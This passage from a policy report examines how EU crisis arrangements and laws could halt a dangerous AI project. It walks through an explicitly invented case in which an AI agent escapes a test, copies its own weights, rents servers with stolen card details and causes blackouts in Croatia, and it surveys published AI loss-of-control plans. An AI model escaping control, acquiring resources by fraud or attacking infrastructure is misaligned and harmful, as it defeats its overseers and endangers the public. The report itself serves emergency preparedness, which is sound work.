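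In scenario A, the emergency mode could help the hospitals. Governments could not ban exports of essential goods to other member states, as Germany and France did with masks in 2020, and they would have to let key workers such as technicians cross borders. The Commission could also ask companies for information, or ask them to prioritise orders for goods in short supply. It could not use the Act to tell a company to stop running an AI agent.

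The emergency mode could even make national halt orders harder to defend. If France blocked an AI service that a company in Ireland sold across the EU, it would be restricting trade in services between member states. While the emergency mode is active, such restrictions must be justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and governments must lift them once they are no longer needed. France could satisfy these conditions if the service was plainly dangerous. If the evidence was secret or disputed, the company would have a stronger complaint, especially if France had left a similar French service alone.

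IMERA could still help a government that wants a halt. Its procedures for exchanging information could reveal that nine countries had each blocked the same service in a different way, and the Commission could urge them to adopt the same rules. But in scenario B there may be no disruption to the single market, in which case the Council would have no reason to activate the emergency mode.

### The options compared

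In the table, "reaches" means that the instrument could legally require someone to stop training, running or supplying the dangerous system.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it can bind | Scenario A: damage in the EU | Scenario B: training run in a member state | Scenario C: system run from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 122 regulation | Council by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal | Governments and companies | Reaches it | Possibly, if the expected economic harm is well supported | Reaches supply and use in the EU only |
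| Article 93 of the AI Act | Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Partly: the provider's own service, but not copies that others control | Probably not, except perhaps further training of a model already on sale | Reaches supply in the EU only |
| IMERA emergency mode | Council by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal | Mainly governments | No, but it can help supplies and workers cross borders | No | No, and it may limit national blocks |
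| New single-market law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Governments and companies | Reaches it, but probably too late | Reaches it, but probably too late | Reaches supply and use in the EU, but probably too late |
| Flexibility clause | Council unanimously, with Parliament's consent | Governments and companies | Possibly, if no government objects | Possibly, but the host can veto it | Possibly, for supply and use in the EU |
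| Sanctions | Council unanimously | People and companies under EU jurisdiction | Only if the EU can identify someone to sanction | Unsuitable for a company in a member state | Could ban dealings with the developer in the EU |

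## How would the arrangements handle national orders to halt an AI project?

National governments would probably issue the first halt orders in an AI emergency, because a regulator with the right powers can act within hours. The EU's arrangements would then have to handle a situation in which only some governments had ordered a halt.

### An invented case

This case is invented, and the choice of countries is arbitrary. In March 2027, while Lithuania holds the Presidency, the Swedish subsidiary of an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test. The agent has copied its weights out of the company's network. Some copies are running at a data centre in Portugal, on servers the agent rented with stolen card details.

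#### Monday: the warning

The subsidiary calls the Swedish government and reports to the AI Office, using the Commission's template for serious incidents, which is described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The company decides when to do this. The Code of Practice would give it five days, but it could plausibly call sooner. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the summer 2026 hacking incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

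Sweden orders the subsidiary to stop running the agent, keep its logs and help find the copies. The case assumes that Swedish law allows this. The order binds the subsidiary and data centres in Sweden, but not the American parent or the Portuguese data centre.

The Portuguese government may not yet know that the copies are there. If Sweden asks it for help and gets none, Sweden can call the data-centre company, which could cut off a customer for paying with stolen cards and wouldn't have to wait for any government. This would be the quickest way to end the emergency, provided the company can tell which of its customers is the agent.

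#### Tuesday: activation

Sweden invites Lithuania to activate the IPCR in full. Portugal's ambassador calls this premature because nobody has reported any damage. Lithuania consults the Commission and the High Representative, then activates it anyway. The Commission and the EEAS must now produce reports, but Portugal has no new duty.

Portugal cannot veto this, though its objection might lead a more cautious Presidency to choose information-sharing mode instead.

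#### Wednesday: the first common report

The Commission and the EEAS decide what goes into the first ISAA report, with guidance from Lithuania. They have more information to draw on than they would have had a year earlier. In July 2026 the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (Fortune, 2026), and the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation. By October the office had also asked providers of the most advanced models about security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office might therefore already have the company's description of the safeguards that have just failed.

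The report includes Sweden's test results and a list of national measures. It does not say how many copies are running in Portugal or what they are doing, because only the data centre and the Portuguese authorities could find that out. Portugal has only a weak duty to contribute, but if it withholds these details, the other governments will at least see that they are missing.

#### Thursday: the roundtable

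The power fails overnight in 600,000 Croatian homes. The grid operator alerts the national cybersecurity team, and analysts in several countries trace the malicious commands to the data centre in Portugal. Tracing them within a day is optimistic, since attackers often relay commands through other people's machines. Croatia asks for generators through the UCPM.

Lithuania invites the company's engineers and a US official to a roundtable, though neither has to come. Participants draft a plan under which every country with copies of the agent would order them shut down at 6 p.m. on Saturday, after saving evidence for investigators. Portugal wants to wait until Tuesday because the same data centre runs booking systems for Portuguese clinics, and technicians cannot yet separate them from the agent. The roundtable cannot bind Portugal or anyone else, but Lithuania can send the draft to the ambassadors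 without Portugal's agreement.

#### Friday: the ambassadors' meeting

In Coreper, every ambassador except Portugal's supports the Saturday deadline. Ministers normally adopt Council conclusions by consensus, so Portugal can stop the text from becoming the Council's formal position. Lithuania can then publish it as the Presidency's own conclusions and record that 26 governments support it, though the text would not be binding in either form.

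Each government must now use its own law. Portugal may already have a suitable power, because the NIS2 directive requires member states to let their authorities give large cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. If so, Portugal could order the halt but is choosing not to. Such a power would be much harder to use in scenario B, where no attack has occurred.

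#### Saturday: Croatia's invocation

On Saturday evening, three other governments switch off the copies they have found. Portugal leaves its copies running, and the Croatian grid fails again a few hours later. Croatia has already used its own crews and asked for help through the UCPM, so it declares itself clearly overwhelmed and invokes the solidarity clause, which it can do without any other government's agreement.

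Lithuania must now keep the IPCR fully active. Portugal has to assist Croatia but can choose how, so it can probably meet that duty by sending eight grid engineers and leaving the servers on.

#### Sunday: aid

The Commission sends generators from rescEU, other governments offer more, and Croatian authorities direct them to hospitals and water pumps. If Portugal refused to send anything else, it would make little difference to the relief effort. The aid keeps people safe while the copies in Portugal go on attacking the grid.

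#### The second Monday: the Commission's proposals

The Commission considers a demand under Article 93 of the AI Act. The demand could bind the model's provider but not the Portuguese data centre, and the provider would rely on the research exemption. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter said the summer 2026 incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but that legal experts questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

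The Commission therefore also proposes a regulation under Article 122 TFEU that would ban anyone in the EU from running the agent and require data-centre companies to search for it. Two blackouts make the regulation easy to justify on economic grounds. Commissioners decide by majority, so the Portuguese commissioner, with one of 27 votes, cannot block the proposal alone, but the proposal is not legally binding.

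#### Wednesday: the Council vote

Portugal votes against the regulation but has too few allies to block a qualified majority. Once in force, the regulation binds the data-centre company directly, and Portugal must enforce it. This is the first time in ten days that anyone outside Portugal has placed a legal duty on the data centre.

If the Portuguese authorities still do nothing, the Commission can take Portugal to court, but that would be slow. The company may give in sooner, because it would be breaking EU law for as long as it kept the servers on, and the Croatian grid operator could sue it for damages. Its lawyers would probably tell it to comply without waiting for a minister to act.

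Two days between proposal and vote would be very fast, though the Council froze Russia's reserves about as quickly. Even then, the American parent company could keep the original weights and continue the project.

Portugal would most likely have given in earlier, perhaps after the second blackout, when clinic bookings no longer seemed a good reason to wait, but nothing would have compelled it to do so before the Council vote.

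### Why governments hesitate to halt

A government that orders a halt bears the cost immediately, but the benefit depends on whether other governments halt too. Suppose switching off the Portuguese servers would cost Portugal €100 million, and a blackout at home would cost it €400 million. If every other country is about to halt, Portugal should too, because it would spend €100 million to avoid losing €400 million. But if one copy of the AI survives in Greece, Portugal could spend the €100 million and still have the blackout. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Each government wants to halt if it trusts the others to do so, and a good meeting can create that trust.

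A training run is harder to stop because the company can move it. Suppose Sweden stops a run, and the parent company offers to restart it in Portugal with an investment worth €300 million to the country. The run's expected cost to the EU is €2 billion, including €100 million to Portugal. Portugal would gain €200 million on balance by accepting, while the EU as a whole would lose far more than it gained. Portugal would have the same reason to accept even if it knew that all 26 other governments had refused, and it might get a better offer. It would need a legal duty, a payment or the prospect of serious diplomatic consequences to refuse. None of the EU's three crisis arrangements compensates a country for the cost of a halt.

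AI companies face the same problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Twenty companies had pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below set limits. Eight of them never published the safety frameworks they had promised.

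EU governments also want more AI investment, as their leaders made clear in Dublin. A minister who had spent three years attracting a data centre would be reluctant to close it because of another country's test results.

Agreement is even harder because each party holds different evidence. In the invented case, Sweden has the company's test results, Portugal has access to the servers, Croatia has the damaged grid, and the American parent has the original model. Each also has a reason to be selective about what it shares. Swedish officials may want to show that the escape was unforeseeable. Portuguese officials may worry that admitting the copies caused the blackout would expose a local company to lawsuits. The others have to decide how much of each account to believe, and a government that prefers to wait can always ask for more evidence.

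### What meetings can change

Meetings can give governments the same facts. Portugal's ambassador could call Sweden's warning premature on Tuesday, but by Thursday everyone at the meeting had seen the trace leading to the data centre. A common report also helps ministers defend a halt at home, because they can point to an assessment that their own officials did not write.

A shared date matters even more for an agent that can copy itself. If Spain switches off its copies on Thursday and Italy on Saturday, the agent has two days to move from Spain to Italy. Governments would have to act in the same minute and keep the time secret from the agent. If it has broken into government email, officials might have to agree on the time by phone or in person.

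Peer pressure works best on a government that is embarrassed to be the last holdout. If Portugal were alone in holding out, it would find it awkward to sit opposite Croatia's ambassador during a blackout, and it may want Croatia's vote on something else next month. Pressure works less well when several governments hold out together, because five reluctant governments can present themselves as the prudent ones.

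A joint demand would also help member states deal with the parent company and the US government. The engineers who can find the copies should not have to answer 27 different questionnaires. The company would find a joint demand harder to ignore, especially if the Commission can credibly threaten its access to the European market. US officials would receive one request instead of several contradictory ones.

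Meetings cannot give a government a legal power it lacks, pay for the lost business or force the parent to hand over its logs. They cannot show that a country has switched off its copies as promised, unless it lets others check. They may cause delay if governments that could act at once wait for the next roundtable. Sweden was right not to wait, because only its order stopped any copies before Saturday.

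### Published plans for AI emergencies

Researchers have published several emergency plans for AI, mostly for governments in general, the United States or China. In early work, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) applied lessons from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to the US government. Loss of control was one of their three scenarios. The American think tank CNAS (2025) also called for better-informed policymakers and a quick response.

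The most detailed plan based on an existing national system comes from a paper on China by Zhang and colleagues, which first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. A Chinese standards committee then issued guidance for companies that sets out four levels of severity and four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

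Zhang and colleagues suggest that, before an emergency, developers decide which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. During an emergency, developers would restrict access to the model, and cloud companies would cut off the computing power that a runaway system needs to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for mistakes without assigning blame. The paper focuses mainly on prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The EU's three crisis arrangements mostly deal with emergencies that have already begun.

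A central government like China's can also act without persuading 26 others. In early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's plan therefore gives the EU little guidance on how to deal with a reluctant member state.

A study from the research organisation RAND is closer to the invented case. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments had no common framework for such incidents and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Gruetzemacher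 (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the latter, the priority is to limit what the AI can attack. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) combines emergency response with testing and monitoring that would have to continue indefinitely.

The EU has some of the elements these authors recommend:

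| Element | Proposed by | Does the EU have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports from developers | Somani and colleagues | Yes, but the research exemption may cover escapes during tests |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Somani and colleagues | Yes, at the AI Office |
| Safeguards planned for each level of dangerous capability | Zhang and colleagues | Partly, through the voluntary Code of Practice |
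| A threshold for starting an emergency response | Somani and colleagues | No, the Presidency judges each case |
| Cloud companies that watch for runaway copies | Zhang and colleagues | Not in the crisis arrangements |
| Suspension of access to a dangerous model | Zhang and colleagues | Partly, through Article 93, once the model is on the market |
| Investment in resilience | Gruetzemacher | Partly, through rescEU and the cyber reserve |
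| Regular exercises on AI incidents | Zhang and colleagues | None is publicly known |

The missing threshold is partly an advantage, because the Presidency can act on a vague warning without proving that it meets a definition. But without one, Sweden and Portugal can look at the same facts and disagree about whether there is a crisis. The proposal *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that governments must escalate early enough for cross-border coordination to help, and that their triggers must work for new kinds of AI risk.

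Such triggers are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a five-level warning scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents with systems in use, or several research findings that agree. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The invented case might rate around level 2 on Monday and level 4 or 5 by Saturday. If the rule had been to start the EU's response at level 4, the response would not have begun until the power failed in Croatia. For a training run that has harmed nobody, governments would need a lower trigger and would have to accept some false alarms.

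### Has the EU rehearsed this?

No publicly known EU exercise has covered an attempt by governments to halt a dangerous AI system. The closest are exercises on hybrid threats and cyberattacks, which test many of the same procedures.

EU Integrated Resolve 2024 included a simulated activation of the IPCR, a debate among member states' ambassadors and work by the ERCC, according to Lokmat Times. Officials from 24 member states, the United States and Norway took part. Its hybrid scenarios included the evacuation of EU citizens from a conflict zone. The next edition ran from 19 October to 20 November 2026 and again used a hybrid crisis, set both inside and outside the EU (The Brussels Times, *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders*, 2026). The public description does not mention AI, though the full script may have included it.

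Some 5,000 experts took part in Cyber Europe, the first EU-wide test of the Cyber Blueprint, on 10 and 11 June 2026. The scenario was an attack on rail and maritime networks, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). This would be good practice for responding to the Croatian blackout. But in a typical cyber exercise the attacker is a criminal or a foreign state, so nobody has to decide whether to shut down a legitimate company's project.

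The May 2026 wargame on the mutual defence clause was meant to find gaps and map what each member state could contribute, according to Politis' *EU Puts Mutual Defence Clause to the Test*. A similar exercise for AI could identify which governments can legally order an AI project to halt.

The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. The European Commission's *Programme of major crisis management exercises* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027, lists "No exercise planned" for DG CNECT, though the department does join other departments' exercises. The programme predates the AI Office's enforcement powers. Civil protection officials have discussed AI more recently, but the European Commission's *AI for emergency and crisis management* (2026), a background note for one of their meetings, is about how responders can use AI.

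In the United States, RAND has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, named for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Participants act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. They do not have to persuade 26 other governments, so an EU version would need a player representing a government that, like Portugal's, has reasons to say no.

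The EU could copy one of the other exercises in the Commission's programme. In March 2024, officials and online companies rehearsed a voluntary protocol for stopping the rapid spread of terrorist content after an attack. An AI exercise would likewise need to include developers and cloud companies, since they would have to find the copies of the AI system and switch them off.

The other is ECUREX, an annual test of the EU's alert system for nuclear accidents. Officials simulate a severe radiological emergency and check that the warning reaches the Commission's duty officers and the participating countries. An AI version could start with a simulated call from a developer on a Friday night and measure how long each of the 27 governments takes to find an official with the authority to shut down a data centre.
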